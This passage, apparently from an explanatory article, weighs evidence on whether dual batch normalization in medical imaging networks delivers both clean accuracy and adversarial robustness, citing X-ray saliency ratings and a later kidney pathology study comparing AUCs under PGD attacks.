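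Two pieces of evidence suggest, but don't establish, that the clean branch was used. AUC barely changed when the training budget rose from 0.005 to 0.04 (about 1/255 to 10/255), whereas stronger adversarial training usually lowers the adversarial branch's performance on clean images. In the published version of the paper, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) also credit the standard BN with preserving accuracy and the adversarial BN with preserving robustness.

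The same uncertainty affects their other main result. Six radiologists scored maps of the pixels that most influenced each network from 0 to 5 for how well they pointed to the disease. On X-rays, the average was 2.69 for dual BN, 2.20 for adversarial training with one BN and 0.57 for ordinary training. If the maps came from one branch and the AUCs from the other, a hospital could not get both benefits from a single mode.

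Several of the same researchers were more cautious in a later study of tissue slides, *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022). They write that adversarial training and dual BN both require precise knowledge of the attack used at inference. On unattacked kidney cancer slides, the AUC was 0.960 with ordinary training, 0.954 with adversarial training and 0.946 with dual BN. Dual BN protected the network well against PGD, but no better than adversarial training, which has only one mode.
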